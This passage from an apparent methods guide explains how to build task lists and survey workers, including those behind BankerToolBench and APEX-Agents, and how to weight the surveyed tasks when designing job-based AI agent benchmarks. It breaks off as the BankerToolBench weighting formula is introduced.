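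O\*NET has two drawbacks as the basis for a benchmark: it can be out of date because the US Department of Labor updates it infrequently, and the updates draw on small samples (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025, *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*). A designer can check both for a particular occupation in O\*NET's *Task Statements* file, which gives the date of each entry and the number of workers who supplied information about the task.

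The other drawback is that the task descriptions are vague. Governments compile occupational databases mainly for people who are looking for work or planning a career, according to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), and they don't need much detail. When researchers at Epoch AI looked up the O\*NET occupation closest to their own field, computer and information research scientists, the first task listed was "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That doesn't give enough detail to write a benchmark task or to decide whether an existing one matches.

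Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty AI research tasks, which the researchers collected by reading earlier work and brainstorming. They split a task if AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. A benchmark designer could do the same wherever an agent might be good at one part and bad at the other. For example, "Build a merger model" should probably become at least two tasks if agents can write the formulas but can't find the right inputs. The weakness of Epoch AI's method is that people who brainstorm tend to remember the interesting parts of a job, and the researchers invite readers to report missing tasks.

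Job advertisements are more current than O\*NET and exist in huge numbers, so they are good for detecting new tasks. They describe everyday work less well, because employers write them to attract applicants and have no reason to mention the tedious parts.

Language models can turn such material into a draft list in hours. In *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks* (2026), a model labelled groups of sentences from job postings and merged the duplicates, and a model then judged the resulting taxonomy on qualities such as consistency and completeness. Meisenbacher and colleagues note that O\*NET staff have recently used ChatGPT to extend their taxonomy. Models are well suited to sorting and merging, but their judgments of completeness deserve less trust, because a duty that no posting mentions will also be missing from the taxonomy they are judging.

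### What the lists miss

The best evidence on tasks missing from O\*NET comes from interviews. In *TaskNet*, a Stanford working paper from October, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) compared O\*NET with workers' own accounts of what they do. The researchers used an automated system to interview 132 workers in six occupations and condensed their 2,726 task reports into 202 statements. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted the statements, but Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, cautions that this doesn't mean the public database now contains them. Another 318 workers rated the statements for relevance and importance.

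Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) cites a research post by Mercor that attributes five of the new or altered tasks to AI adoption, including designing prompts and reviewing legal material written by a model.

The figure of 79 makes O\*NET look worse than it is. Wang, Haupt and colleagues also checked both lists against reports from workers whose interviews they had not used to build TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89 percent of the tasks these workers reported, and O\*NET covered 79 percent. TaskNet's many additional statements raised coverage by only 10 percentage points, which suggests that many of them describe uncommon duties or divide common ones more finely. Coverage of tasks in job postings was nearly equal, at 72.5 percent for TaskNet and 70.2 percent for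 O\*NET.

Even so, a gap of 21 percent can change what a benchmark score means. Suppose a designer samples perfectly from a list that covers 79 percent of the tasks workers report, and an agent succeeds at 90 percent of the sampled tasks. If it fails at everything missing from the list, its success rate over all the reported tasks is about 71 percent (0.79 × 90). If it succeeds at everything missing, the rate is about 92 percent. The benchmark can't show where in this range the true rate falls, and adding more tasks from the same list won't help.

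Interviews also miss tasks. TaskNet matched only 75 percent of the 118 tasks that O\*NET lists for the six occupations. Some of the other 30 or so may be obsolete, but some are probably real tasks that nobody mentioned. The 132 interviews average 22 per occupation. If 5 percent of the people in an occupation do a certain task, the chance that a random sample of 22 includes none of them is 0.95²², or about 32 percent. It takes 59 interviews to bring that chance below 5 percent, and even then the people who do the task may forget to mention it.

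The two methods miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. A designer can start with the O\*NET entries, add tasks found in interviews and recent job postings, and ask everyone who later rates the list what is missing. The resulting list will be too long, with near-duplicates and tasks that hardly anyone does.

### Screening the list with a panel

The industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple way to shorten such a list in 1975. Each member of a panel of experts says whether an item is essential to the job, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The content validity ratio is then

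$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of experts and $n$ is the number who call the item essential. If 32 of 40 experts call a task essential, the ratio is (32 − 20)/20 = 0.6. It is 1 if all the experts agree that the task is essential, 0 if exactly half of them think so, and −1 if none do. The ratio contains no more information than the percentage of experts who chose "essential", but the zero point makes it obvious when a task lacks a majority.

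The same ratio is weaker evidence of agreement when the panel is small. Four experts out of five also give 0.6, but if experts decided by tossing a coin, at least four out of five would call a task essential about 19 percent of the time. At least 32 out of 40 would do so about once in 11,000 panels. Lawshe therefore set a higher minimum ratio for smaller panels. But doing better than chance is a low standard for a large panel. With 40 experts, 26 votes are enough (a ratio of 0.3), even though the other 14 experts think people can do the job without the task. Most designers will want a stricter cutoff, and they should choose it before they see the votes.

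A mixed panel can produce misleading ratios. Suppose 20 of the 40 experts work on mergers and 20 on corporate debt. A task that every merger banker considers essential and no debt banker does will get a ratio of 0 and drop off the list, and so will a task that is essential only to the debt bankers. The list will keep only the work that both groups share, which may be the least distinctive part of either job. The designer should calculate the ratio for each group separately or narrow the definition of the job.

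The panel may also drop rare tasks with serious consequences, because some experts will take "essential" to mean "frequent". It is safer to keep such tasks for the survey, which asks about frequency and consequences separately. The panel can vote only on the tasks it is shown, unless the designer leaves space for additions. If nobody wrote down that junior bankers spend their evenings reconciling two versions of the same spreadsheet, that task won't make the list, even if every panelist considers it essential.

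### How much work benchmarks cover

Once researchers have a list of tasks for the whole economy, they can match existing benchmarks to it to see what designers have chosen to test. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, did this for 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They sampled about 10,000 of these and had a language model match each one to O\*NET's occupations and work activities. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement with the model was about 90 percent.

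The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of US employment. Management, law, and architecture and engineering get very little attention, although most of their work is digital:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

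Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that benchmark designers favor software work because it is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check. GDPval had the best combined coverage of work categories and skills in the comparison, despite its small size. Its 220 public tasks covered 47.8 percent of the categories and 58.5 percent of the skills.

These percentages are a generous measure of coverage, though, because a job family seems to count as soon as any benchmark example matches it. All 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5 percent of the categories of work, which corresponds to 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families.

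Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, uses a much stricter measure. Mercor selected 29 benchmarks, had a language model match their prompts to O\*NET tasks, and counted a task as covered only if at least five prompts matched it. By this standard the benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or 4.9 percent. Only 208 of the 923 occupations have any covered tasks, and those average between four and five each. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

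Mercor has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells data for training AI and could fill the gaps in coverage. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Several of Mercor's choices also lower the coverage figures, as it acknowledges. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which understates coverage. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which left out some software benchmarks, and excluded benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved.

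The five-prompt threshold lowers the count further, but it is hardly too strict, since five prompts are few for judging whether an agent can do a task. A threshold of one would have counted tasks that a benchmark barely tests. The 90 percent figure is less useful to a designer, because it includes the hours of roofers and hairdressers, whose work no benchmark of office software could cover.

Mercor also found that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with larger total wages, and concluded that AI researchers are turning to the largest labour markets first. This is hard to reconcile with the neglect of management that Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found. Part of the explanation may be that Mercor gave preference to economically valuable tasks when it chose the 29 benchmarks, which would produce some of the pattern. The 29 include its own APEX benchmarks, which cover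 corporate law. The map shows some coverage for five of seven legal occupations, but Mercor notes that coverage is greater for lawyers and barely extends to legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about equally exposed to AI.

Both studies also miss duties that O\*NET does not list. For example, if no benchmark tests the review of AI-written legal documents, neither study can report that omission until someone adds the duty to O\*NET.

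## Surveying the people who do the job

A list of tasks doesn't show how much of the job each task takes up or which mistakes do the most damage, so the next step is to survey people who know the job. Lau and colleagues surveyed 193 investment bankers for BankerToolBench. Two other recent surveys, one for the benchmark APEX-Agents and one led by University of Cambridge researchers, used quite different questions, and comparing them shows what each format can and can't reveal.

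### Whom to ask

Respondents should resemble the people whose job the benchmark covers in seniority, specialism and type of employer. Lau and colleagues recruited both inside and outside Handshake's own network, and looked for people who had worked full-time for more than a year at one of 15 highly reputed investment banks. They stratified recruitment by role and type of organisation so that no group would dominate by accident. Of the final 193 respondents, 44 percent were analysts and 42.5 percent were associates, the two most junior grades. About 80 percent had between one and four years of experience.

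That is a good match for a benchmark about junior bankers. The main weakness is that 73 percent of the respondents were former bankers and only 26 percent, or about 50 people, still did the work. Former bankers describe the job as they remember it. How much this matters depends on how long ago they left, which Lau and colleagues don't report. Someone who left in 2019 can't know whether analysts now start a company profile from a chatbot's draft. But former bankers have less reason to make the job sound difficult.

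A designer with both kinds of respondent can compare their answers. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison between employees of companies the researchers worked with and people they recruited online. The two groups' answers about what each work activity requires had an average correlation of 0.80, about the same as would be expected between two random halves of one group. This was good evidence that the researchers could pool the groups. If current and former bankers agreed that well, the 73 percent would be much less worrying.

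Survey respondents can also have too much experience. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 227 people from Mercor's talent marketplace, with an average of 10.8 years of experience: 58 financial and investment analysts, 77 management consultants and 92 lawyers. Many people with that much experience supervise junior staff, so they know what they delegate but may have forgotten how long it takes to reconcile two sets of accounts. They would be better respondents for a benchmark of senior work.

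### What to ask about each task

Lau and colleagues showed bankers a proposed list of junior workflows in five areas: financial modelling, valuation, client and marketing materials, managing the process and timetable of a deal, and due diligence (checking a company before a transaction). The bankers gave each workflow five ratings:

| Rating | Points | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
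| Frequency | 8 | Never | Almost every day |
| Duration, including revisions | 11 | Under 15 minutes | Over a year |
| Consequence of an error for the deal or client | 5 | No risk | Severe risk |
| Skill needed to do it accurately | 5 | No specialised skill | Expert-level skill |
| Skill needed to do it quickly | 5 | No specialised skill | Expert-level skill |

Asking about frequency and duration separately makes sense because most people can say they update a valuation every week and that it takes four hours, but few could say this comes to about 200 hours a year. The consequence rating picks up tasks that are rare or short but dangerous to get wrong, such as checking the share count in a merger document. The two skill ratings can differ, since almost anyone could format a slide deck correctly given a whole day, but doing it in an hour takes practice.

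Vidgen and colleagues asked for percentages instead. Respondents first divided their working time among six headings:

| Share of working time | All 227 | Analysts | Consultants | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core activities | 47.4% | 47.2% | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| Meetings | 14.3% | 14.7% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| Communications | 13.5% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| Administration | 10.5% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
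| Learning | 9.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Non-productive time | 5.1% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 4.5% |

Respondents then described their core activities in their own words and gave the percentage of core time each one took. The researchers read the descriptions and sorted them into 18 categories. Analysts spent 23.5 percent of their core time on financial modelling, 13.6 percent on research and 11.9 percent on preparing and giving presentations. Core activities take up 47.2 percent of an analyst's working time, so modelling accounts for only about 11 percent of the total (0.472 × 23.5).

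Percentages have to add up to 100, so a respondent can't claim that every activity takes up a lot of time. The percentages also show how much of the job lies outside the task list. An agent that did every core activity perfectly would cover less than half of these people's working hours. BankerToolBench's ratings can't show this, because each one is about a single workflow and the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total.

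The APEX survey's categories are broad. "Financial modelling" includes merger models, debt models and much else, so a designer can't use the 23.5 percent figure to decide how many of each to write. Lau and colleagues complain that APEX-Agents doesn't detail how professionals were surveyed to arrive at a representative mix of tasks. This is only partly fair, because Vidgen and colleagues do describe their survey. But their only account of how they used it is that they shared the analysis with the task writers and that it informed their work.

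Prunty and colleagues instead wanted to match AI systems to work by the mental capabilities the work requires. Their respondents worked in six broad fields, from warehousing to programming. Each chose the five most important activities in their role from a list of 18, ranked them, and reported the weekly hours they spent on each. For each activity, they then imagined building a robot helper, picked the five capabilities it would need most from another list of 18, and divided 100 points among them.

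A survey needs to cover both importance and time because, in their results, the two ranked activities differently. "Checking" was the third most important activity on average, and people who chose it spent 10.2 hours a week on it. "Computer use" came fifth in importance but took the most time, at 15.7 hours. A benchmark based on hours rather than importance would therefore contain more computer use and less checking. The hours can't be used directly as shares, though, because the activities overlap. Someone who analyses data for three hours has usually been using a computer for those same three hours.

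Choosing five activities keeps the questionnaire to about half an hour, but it discards information. Prunty and colleagues gave five points to a respondent's top activity, one point to the fifth and none to the rest. An activity that everybody considered the sixth most important would score zero, the same as one nobody did. Only about 20 people supplied the capability ratings for coding. A designer who needs to allocate tasks across a whole job should have people rate every task they do.

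The capability question is also less useful for a job benchmark. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to observe their own thinking. Their respondents seldom chose spatial reasoning or awareness of their own thought processes, perhaps because people use these without conscious effort. If the benchmark consists of pieces of the job, an agent that lacks a necessary capability will fail the task whether or not anyone listed that capability.

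### Wording the tasks

Specific task descriptions generally produce better ratings than general ones. A banker can easily say whether they did "Build a merger model that compares payment in cash and in shares" last month, but "support transactions" could include almost anything. *Call Me Old Fashioned*, a study in Virginia Tech's repository, found that ratings of specific elements of a job were closer to an external analysis of the same job than overall ratings were.

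The best-known figures on agreement between raters come from *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003), which combined 299 estimates from 46 studies. They measure how consistently raters order the tasks, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is none. The average was 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for general activities such as "supervising the work of others". But the studies had different numbers of raters and items, and adjusting for this made the gap much smaller. With 25 raters and 100 items, specific tasks scored 0.57 and general activities 0.52, and with 5 raters general activities scored slightly higher. So the case for specific wording depends more on accuracy and the needs of the benchmark than on agreement.

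Specific wording also makes the list longer. In *A Framework of Sources of Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, Morgeson and Campion describe an imaginary but recognisable case in which workers have to rate 300 similar-sounding tasks at the end of the day before they can go for a beer, so they circle answers without reading. Morgeson and Campion add that careless answers are a particular danger when many of the listed tasks don't apply to the respondent, because people then tick tasks they have never done.

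Lau and colleagues presented the workflows in random order, so that the effects of fatigue would be spread over all workflows instead of always affecting those at the end. Bankers rated only the workflows they had direct experience of, which shortened the form and kept out guesses.

The direct-experience rule can distort the frequency ratings. Suppose one banker in ten prepares bond maturity charts almost every day and the other nine never do. If the nine skip the question, the average rating will be close to the top of the scale, and the charts will look as common as a task that every banker does daily. The designer should record how many respondents do each task, or count people without experience of it as "Never". Lau and colleagues don't explain which averages they used, so readers can't tell whether specialised workflows received too much weight.

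### Finding what the list left out

By the end of a survey, respondents know the list well enough to notice what is missing. Lau and colleagues asked the bankers to name missing workflows in their own areas of work, to guard against construct underrepresentation. Unfortunately, they don't report which workflows the bankers named or how many bankers named one, which would have been the easiest evidence for readers to judge. If 60 of the 193 named the same missing workflow, the original list was poor. If hardly anyone named one, either the list was nearly complete or the bankers skipped the question to finish the survey.

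Even attentive respondents may add little to a long task list. Morgeson and Campion point out that an organisation indirectly tells people what it thinks is important by choosing the items, and people tend to go along with it. The APEX survey avoids this problem by asking free-text questions without showing respondents a list of tasks. A designer can use both methods by asking people to describe their last working week before they see the list, and asking what is missing after they have rated it.

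A task that the hundredth respondent adds has no ratings from the first 99. It is therefore better to ask the open questions and the gap question in a pilot with perhaps 30 people, revise the task list, and only then collect the ratings that will determine the mix of tasks.

### The AI value survey and the interviews

Lau and colleagues also surveyed 129 current and former bankers about the value of AI in their work. Of these, 77 percent were analysts, so this group was more junior than the 193. The respondents estimated how much of a typical week they spent on different kinds of work and how mentally demanding each kind was. Executing deals and preparing pitches (presentations meant to win a client's business) took more than half the week, and the bankers rated both as significantly more demanding than everything else.

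This survey partly fills the gap left by the task ratings, since it shows roughly how much of the week junior bankers spend on the kinds of work BankerToolBench concentrates on. Lau and colleagues used it to decide which workflows were valuable enough to include, which narrows the claim further because junior bankers also spend time on low-value work.

The 129 respondents also rated ten AI tools they had used in banking. The average rating was 3.12 out of 5, and only 10 percent of respondents thought current tools met their needs. The most common complaints were too many errors (78 percent), the amount of checking the output required and unreliability in client work (66 percent each). Only 12 percent mentioned cost. These answers are useful for writing rubrics because they suggest that bankers care more about an undetected wrong number than about a slow or expensive tool. They don't help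 in deciding how many merger models to include, and they will become outdated much faster than the task ratings.

The third source was eight interviews, in which Lau and colleagues tried to learn which junior tasks most affect revenue and the client's outcome. A survey can show that an error in a financing table carries "severe risk", but researchers need a conversation to learn what a bad error looks like and who usually catches it. The interviewees were three analysts, four associates and one managing director. All had worked on mergers and acquisitions, but none listed leveraged finance (lending to companies that already carry a lot of debt). Their comments on the consequences of errors are therefore mostly about mergers, and eight people are far too few to show how common any task is.

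### Cleaning the answers

Lau and colleagues report only one cleaning step, the removal of incomplete responses. Prunty and colleagues started with 539 responses and removed 59 that were incomplete, 66 from people who scored under 50 percent on a quiz about the capabilities they were about to rate, and 4 from people who finished in less than ten minutes. The quiz and the time limit therefore excluded 70 of the 480 people who completed the questionnaire, or about 15 percent.

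If the same proportion of bankers had been inattentive or confused, about 28 of the 193 would have given unreliable ratings, though bankers may be more careful than online respondents. Random answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale. For example, if careful bankers rate a workflow at 7 out of 8 for frequency and 15 percent of respondents answer at random, the average falls to about 6.6 (0.85 × 7 + 0.15 × 4.5). The average for a rare workflow rises in the same way. This makes the job look more uniform than it is and gives common tasks too little weight.

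A designer can look for inattentive respondents by including a task that nobody in the job does, by repeating an item, and by checking for people who gave the same answer throughout. Deleting ratings just because they are far from the average is riskier. The one person who says that a task happens every day may be careless, or may be the only respondent from the team that does it.

### How many respondents are enough

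The standard error of an average is the typical size of the error that comes from having asked these people and not others. For $n$ respondents whose ratings have a standard deviation of $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the ratings of how often bankers do a workflow have a standard deviation of 2 points. With all 193 respondents, the standard error is 2/√193, or 0.14 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.28 points on either side of the average. On an 8-point scale, that is precise enough for most purposes.

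But many workflows belong to a single specialism. Only 16.6 percent of the respondents, about 32 people, worked in debt capital markets, where companies borrow by issuing bonds. If they are the only ones who can rate a bond workflow, the standard error is 2/√32, or 0.35, and the interval extends about 0.7 points on either side of the average. For equity capital markets, with about 21 people, the standard error is 0.44. Two bond workflows with averages of 5.0 and 5.6 could easily be in the wrong order. If all 193 bankers had rated both workflows, the same difference would almost certainly be real.

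The total number of respondents is therefore a poor guide to a survey's quality. Another hundred merger bankers would not have improved the estimates for the bond workflows. A designer who wants a standard error of 0.2 in each of four specialisms should recruit about 100 people from each. If that is too expensive, the designer could reasonably drop the small specialisms and make a narrower claim.

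These calculations account only for chance in who gets surveyed. If former bankers all remember the late nights better than the quiet afternoons, their answers will be wrong in the same direction, and a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

### Agreement between raters

Psychologists have mostly judged job surveys by whether the raters agree. In Dierdorff and Wilson's data, with 25 raters and 100 tasks, the adjusted average agreement was 0.70 for importance and 0.66 for difficulty, but only 0.49 for frequency and 0.45 for time spent. People seem to agree more about which tasks matter than about how often or how long they do them. This is a concern for BankerToolBench, because Lau and colleagues used only frequency and duration to set each workflow's share.

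More raters help. If $r$ is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of $n$ raters is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

A reliability of 0.49 with 25 raters implies that $r$ is about 0.04, so one person's frequency ratings are very unreliable on their own. The formula gives a good reliability of about 0.88 for 193 raters, but only about 0.55 for the 32 in debt capital markets. These figures are rough, because the studies that Dierdorff and Wilson combined covered very different jobs and their results varied widely. The survey is probably sound on the broad pattern of junior banking and weak on the smaller specialisms, which is also what the standard errors suggest.

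Part of the disagreement may arise because each person's own answers vary over time. When people rated the same job twice, on average six and a half weeks apart, the correlation between their answers was 0.69. Some of this inconsistency is carelessness or poor memory, but the job may also have changed. A banker who worked on a live deal in March and on pitches in May could truthfully give different answers.

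Disagreement between people may also be useful information for a benchmark designer, rather than a flaw in the data. *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity* (Weekley, Labrador and colleagues, 2019) lists several studies which suggest that people with the same job title rate it differently because they do it differently. If half the analysts build models all day and the other half make slides, the average rating describes neither group, and the designer should consider splitting the job in two.

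High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. Professional job analysts, who observe and interview workers, agree much more than the workers do (0.91 against 0.61 with 25 raters and 100 tasks). This may be because they see the job more clearly or because they learned the same assumptions in training. Morgeson and Campion warn that pressure to conform can raise agreement artificially, especially in panels that must reach a unanimous view. This is a reason to collect ratings individually, as Lau and colleagues did, before anyone discusses them.

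### Inflation and faulty memory

Morgeson and Campion listed 16 ways in which ratings can go wrong and discussed them with 26 experts, who recognised virtually all of them from practice. One expert, who analysed jobs to set pay, said that everyone they could remember interviewing had asked how the results would affect their salary. People who know what is at stake tend to exaggerate. For example, someone who manages a secretary and the occasional student may report doing a good deal of supervision.

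*Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* (Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues, 2004) reports a field experiment on how people rate their own jobs. According to a summary by Weekley and colleagues, people in the job inflated their ratings of the abilities it requires more than their ratings of its tasks, and supervisors and job analysts did not show this pattern. Saying that one's work requires expert judgement is more flattering, and harder for a colleague to contradict, than saying that one updates a spreadsheet every day.

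BankerToolBench's two skill ratings are therefore the most likely to be inflated, and its frequency ratings are less likely to be. Bankers who answer questions for an AI company might also overstate how much skill their work takes because they fear for their jobs, or because they hope the company will pay them to help train its models. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. A survey designer could test for them by telling half the respondents that the survey is about training new staff, if that is also true.

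People can misreport their work without any motive, simply because they misremember it. Morgeson and Campion note that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example, so they will tend to overreport unusual tasks. A junior banker, for example, will recall a hostile takeover more easily than a routine update to a table of share prices, so a benchmark built from such memories would have too many takeovers. One remedy is to ask about a definite period, such as the last full working week, though this needs more respondents because any single week is untypical.

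### Can anyone check whether the ratings are right?

To check the ratings' accuracy, researchers need something to compare them with, but Weekley and colleagues quote the view that there is no "gold standard" description of a job. They instead used 48 studies of hiring tests, in which 1,533 people had rated how important various personality traits were for a job and 12,210 employees had taken tests of those traits. If the ratings were accurate, the traits that people rated as important should have best predicted employees' performance.

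In three of four job families, traits rated as more important tended to predict performance better. The correlation between importance rating and predictive power was about 0.5 for retail associates and retail managers, 0.56 for customer service representatives, and −0.02 for sales professionals. This evidence is encouraging but imprecise, because each correlation covers only 16 to 21 traits. With 20 traits and a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

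Weekley and colleagues also found that supervisors' ratings were more accurate than those of people in the job, and that raters who said they knew the job extremely well were more accurate than the rest. Raters with more time in the job or the industry were not consistently more accurate. Removing outliers, defined as ratings more than 1.645 standard deviations from the average, did not consistently improve accuracy either, which supports keeping unusual ratings.

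Despite this result, a task survey should include junior bankers rather than rely on supervisors alone. Weekley and colleagues studied personality traits, which supervisors can compare across many employees. For task frequency, they cite an earlier study by Richman and Quiñones in which people who had done the job gave more accurate ratings than people who had observed it. A sensible survey would ask junior bankers how often they do each task and how long it takes, and ask their managers about the consequences of errors, since managers deal with them.

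Duration is the easiest rating to check, because someone can do the task and time it. Vidgen and colleagues timed experts on 96 of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents. The experts had neither written nor reviewed the tasks, and they completed them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, and the average estimate for these tasks was 1.70 hours, so the estimates were 24 percent too high. (Vidgen and colleagues report 33 percent, but they compare the actual time for the 96 tasks with the average estimate for all 480, which was 1.82 hours.) The 1.36 hours that Lau and colleagues quote for the investment banking tasks in APEX-Agents is also an estimate. If it is too high by the same proportion, those tasks take about 1.1 hours.

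Errors in time estimates distort a task mix only when they differ between tasks. If the 24 percent error were the same for every task, each task's share of the time would stay the same. But suppose bankers spend equal time on models and slide decks, and overestimate models by 24 percent while judging slide decks correctly. Models would then appear to take 55 percent of the time and slide decks 45 percent. If they overestimated models by a factor of two, the split would be 67 to 33.

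Lau and colleagues already have most of what they would need to look for such errors. Bankers completed every task in BankerToolBench, so the designers could compare how long merger models, pitch presentations and other workflows took with the durations that the 193 bankers reported in the survey. The reported durations should be longer because they include revisions that managers request. But if they were three times as long for models and only slightly longer for presentations, the designers would have to find out whether managers really send models back that often or bankers misremember.

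## Turning survey ratings into the task mix

After the survey, the designer has a list of workflows with several average ratings for each, and must decide how many benchmark tasks to give each workflow. *A practical guide to test blueprinting* (Raymond and Grande, 2019) describes four stages in making a blueprint: identify the main areas of knowledge and skill, define the specific objectives within them, choose a method of assessment, and set the emphasis for each area. For a job benchmark, the task list and the decision to use work samples cover most of the first three stages, so the survey is mainly used for the fourth.

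If workflow $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the benchmark and an agent averages $s_i$ on it, the total score is

$$S = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

The designer has to choose a rule for combining the ratings into shares, and that choice determines what $S$ means.

### Weighting by time

The simplest rule gives each workflow its share of working time. If people do workflow $i$ $f_i$ times a year and it takes $d_i$ hours each time, then

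$$p_i = \frac{f_i d_i}{\sum_j f_j d_j}$$

and the total score estimates how well the agent would do in an average hour of the job. Weighting by frequency alone would instead estimate how well it handles an average request. Suppose a junior banker gets nine share-price updates in a week, at 20 minutes each, and one merger model that takes 20 hours. An agent that does the updates perfectly but can't build the model scores 90 when the weights follow requests and 13 when they follow hours. A manager who wants to know how often someone will have to step in should look at the 90. The 13 is the better number for anyone who hopes to save on staff.

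Multiplying a task's average frequency by its average duration can overstate the time spent on it when people who do the task more often also do it faster. Suppose one banker builds 100 small models a year at 2 hours each, and another builds 20 large ones at 10 hours each. Both spend 200 hours on models, but multiplying the averages gives 60 × 6, or 360 hours. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its figures for US occupations could be too high for this reason. A survey designer can avoid the problem by multiplying each respondent's frequency and duration before averaging.

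Time is also a poor measure of importance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments as highly important, though they probably spend far more time cutting hair.

### Adding or multiplying frequency and criticality

Licensing exams exist mainly to protect the public from harm (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025, *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*). Exam designers therefore often combine a task's frequency with its criticality, the harm that follows if someone does the task badly. They can add the two ratings, weighted as they choose, or multiply them. Multiplication is associated with Michael Kane, who developed the chain of inferences.

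O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019) show in *Validating the Test Plan Specifications* how much the balance between frequency and criticality matters in an additive rule. They studied the exam that certifies American family doctors, which has 16 content categories. A national survey of doctors' visits supplied the frequency of each diagnosis, and a panel of doctors rated how critical it was to diagnose and treat each condition correctly. The researchers put both measures on a common scale and combined them in seven ways, from frequency alone to criticality alone. Across that range, respiratory illness fell from 12.5 to 6.7 percent of the exam, while female reproductive health rose from 3.2 to 6.5 percent. The exam's existing plan correlated 0.90 with the frequency-only version and 0.50 with the criticality-only version.

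They concluded that choosing the proportions is "a policy decision that will not have an empirical answer". That is true of an exam with several purposes, but a benchmark designer who has already stated a precise claim has less freedom. If the claim is about hours of work, the designer needs to weight tasks by the share of working time they take, even if a panel would prefer other weights.

Multiplying frequency by criticality has a clear meaning if the designer can express criticality as the cost of an error. The product is then the annual loss if every attempt went wrong, and the total score shows how much of that potential loss the agent would avoid. Adding the two ratings gives an index of importance that has no such unit and depends on how the designer scaled them.

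Survey ratings are much cruder than costs, though. Suppose a routine update happens 200 times a year and each error costs \$1,000, while a filing happens twice a year and each error costs \$1 million. Multiplying frequency by cost gives the update 9 percent of the weight and the filing 91 percent. If bankers rate the update 8 for frequency and 2 for consequences, and the filing 3 and 5, multiplying the ratings gives the update 52 percent, and adding them gives it 56 percent. The choice between adding and multiplying hardly matters here, because the rating scales have already hidden most of the difference between the tasks.

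### Letting experts decide

A panel can also set the shares directly. Meazure Learning's *What You Should Know About Creating High Stakes Examinations* describes a common process in which experts rate the tasks for importance, criticality and frequency, review the results, and recommend what share of the exam each section should get. A survey of practitioners then checks the panel's list of competencies.

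Experts can adjust the calculated shares to correct for things the ratings miss, such as a new regulation that will double compliance work next year. But a high total score then shows only that the agent did well on the mix these experts chose, and a different panel might have chosen another. Readers can judge the panel's influence if the designer publishes the calculated shares next to the final ones, with a reason for each change.

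### Minimum shares for rare, dangerous tasks

Suppose checking the share count in a merger document takes two hours and comes up twice a year, in a job with 1,200 hours of file-based work. Its time share is 0.3 percent, which rounds to zero tasks in a benchmark of 100. The score would then not measure whether an agent can do this check, even though a mistake in it could ruin a deal. Including one such task would not help much, since an agent that always failed it would lose only one point.

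A minimum share solves the first problem. The family medicine exam similarly reserves 5 percent each for patient-based systems and population-based care, regardless of frequency. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these categories are hard to match to records of visits, so the exam reserves these shares more because of gaps in the data than because of danger. The same method works for dangerous tasks.

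To solve the second problem, the designer can choose the number of tasks separately from their weight. A benchmark could include five share-count checks, give them a combined weight of 0.3 percent, and report their success rate separately. The total score would still reflect an average hour of work, and a bank could reject any agent that failed one of the five. For a claim that resembles a licence, reporting the rate separately is better than raising the weight, because a high average can still hide a dangerous weakness.

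Scoring rules can also reflect how dangerous a mistake is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes a part of the US medical licensing exam that tests clinical judgement through scenarios and deducts points for critical errors. BankerToolBench gives a critical rubric item 10 points and a desirable one 1 point, but these weights apply only within a task. Lau and colleagues convert each task's result to a percentage and average the percentages, so a task where a mistake could ruin a deal counts as much as one where a mistake would only be embarrassing.

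### The BankerToolBench formula

Lau and colleagues started with the workflows that their AI value survey had identified as economically valuable. For each one, they averaged the frequency ratings and the duration ratings from the job task analysis. They rescaled each set of averages so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1 (min-max scaling), added the two numbers, and divided by the total for all workflows:

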